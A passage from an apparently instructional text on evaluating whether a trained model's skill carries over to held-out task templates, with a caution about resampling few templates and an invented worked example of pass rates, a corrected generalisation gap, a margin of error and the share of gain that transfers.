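The computer has to draw each row as a whole, because a poor training run can lower the score on every template. Phy-Q's learners trained separately for each scenario, so the computer would have to draw their runs separately within each one.

This method also works poorly with five templates, because resampling them gives an interval only about 63 per cent as wide as the standard t interval for small samples. Repeating the whole experiment with other templates held out is better if the researcher has the resources, since that also varies the training templates.

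### A worked example

An invented experiment shows how the checks fit together. A researcher trains a vision-language model on ten rolling templates, half with ramps and half with flat floors. Another ten templates, four with ramps and six with flat floors, are held out. Each template supplies 20 test tasks, and the model gets one attempt at each. A reference model gets the same amount of training on the held-out templates. These are the pass rates in per cent:

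| Agent | New tasks, training templates | Held-out templates | Held-out ramps | Held-out flat floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Untrained model | 18 | 15 | 20 | 12 |
| Trained model | 80 | 35 | 68 | 13 |
| Reference model | – | 70 | 73 | 68 |

The trained model's local score is 80 and its broad score is 35, so the raw gap is 45 points. The reference model reaches 70 on the held-out templates after direct practice, which suggests that these templates are about 10 points harder. Subtracting those 10 points leaves a corrected gap of 35 points.

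The researcher then compares the two models on each held-out template. The reference model's leads, in points, are 5, 0, 10 and 5 on the ramps and 50, 50, 60, 50, 60 and 60 on the flat floors. They average 35 with a standard deviation of 26, so the 95 per cent margin of error for ten templates is

2.26 × 26 / √10 ≈ 19 points.

The corrected gap is therefore between about 16 and 54 points, and the choice of templates is unlikely to explain it. Nine more training runs show the same pattern.

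The results also pass the other checks. For 199 of the 200 held-out tasks, at least one action available to the model works, and only 2 per cent of its answers in each test are illegal. The training data includes both kinds of surface, so the rule wasn't missing from it.

Training partly carried over to the held-out templates, raising the score on them from 15 to 35. Direct practice raised it to 70, so training gave the model (35 − 15) / (70 − 15), or 36 per cent, of the gain from direct practice. Nearly all of this improvement came from the ramps. On the flat floors, the trained model did no better than the untrained one, although it had passed most new tasks from its flat training templates.

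The researcher can conclude that this training did not produce a rolling rule that covers both surfaces. Concluding that the model learned no rule would be wrong, because its skill with ramps carried over almost completely to new layouts. Because training included only five flat templates, the researcher also can't tell whether the method can't learn the wider rule or needs more layouts to do so. Training on 20 flat templates, with the same total number of tasks, would help answer that.
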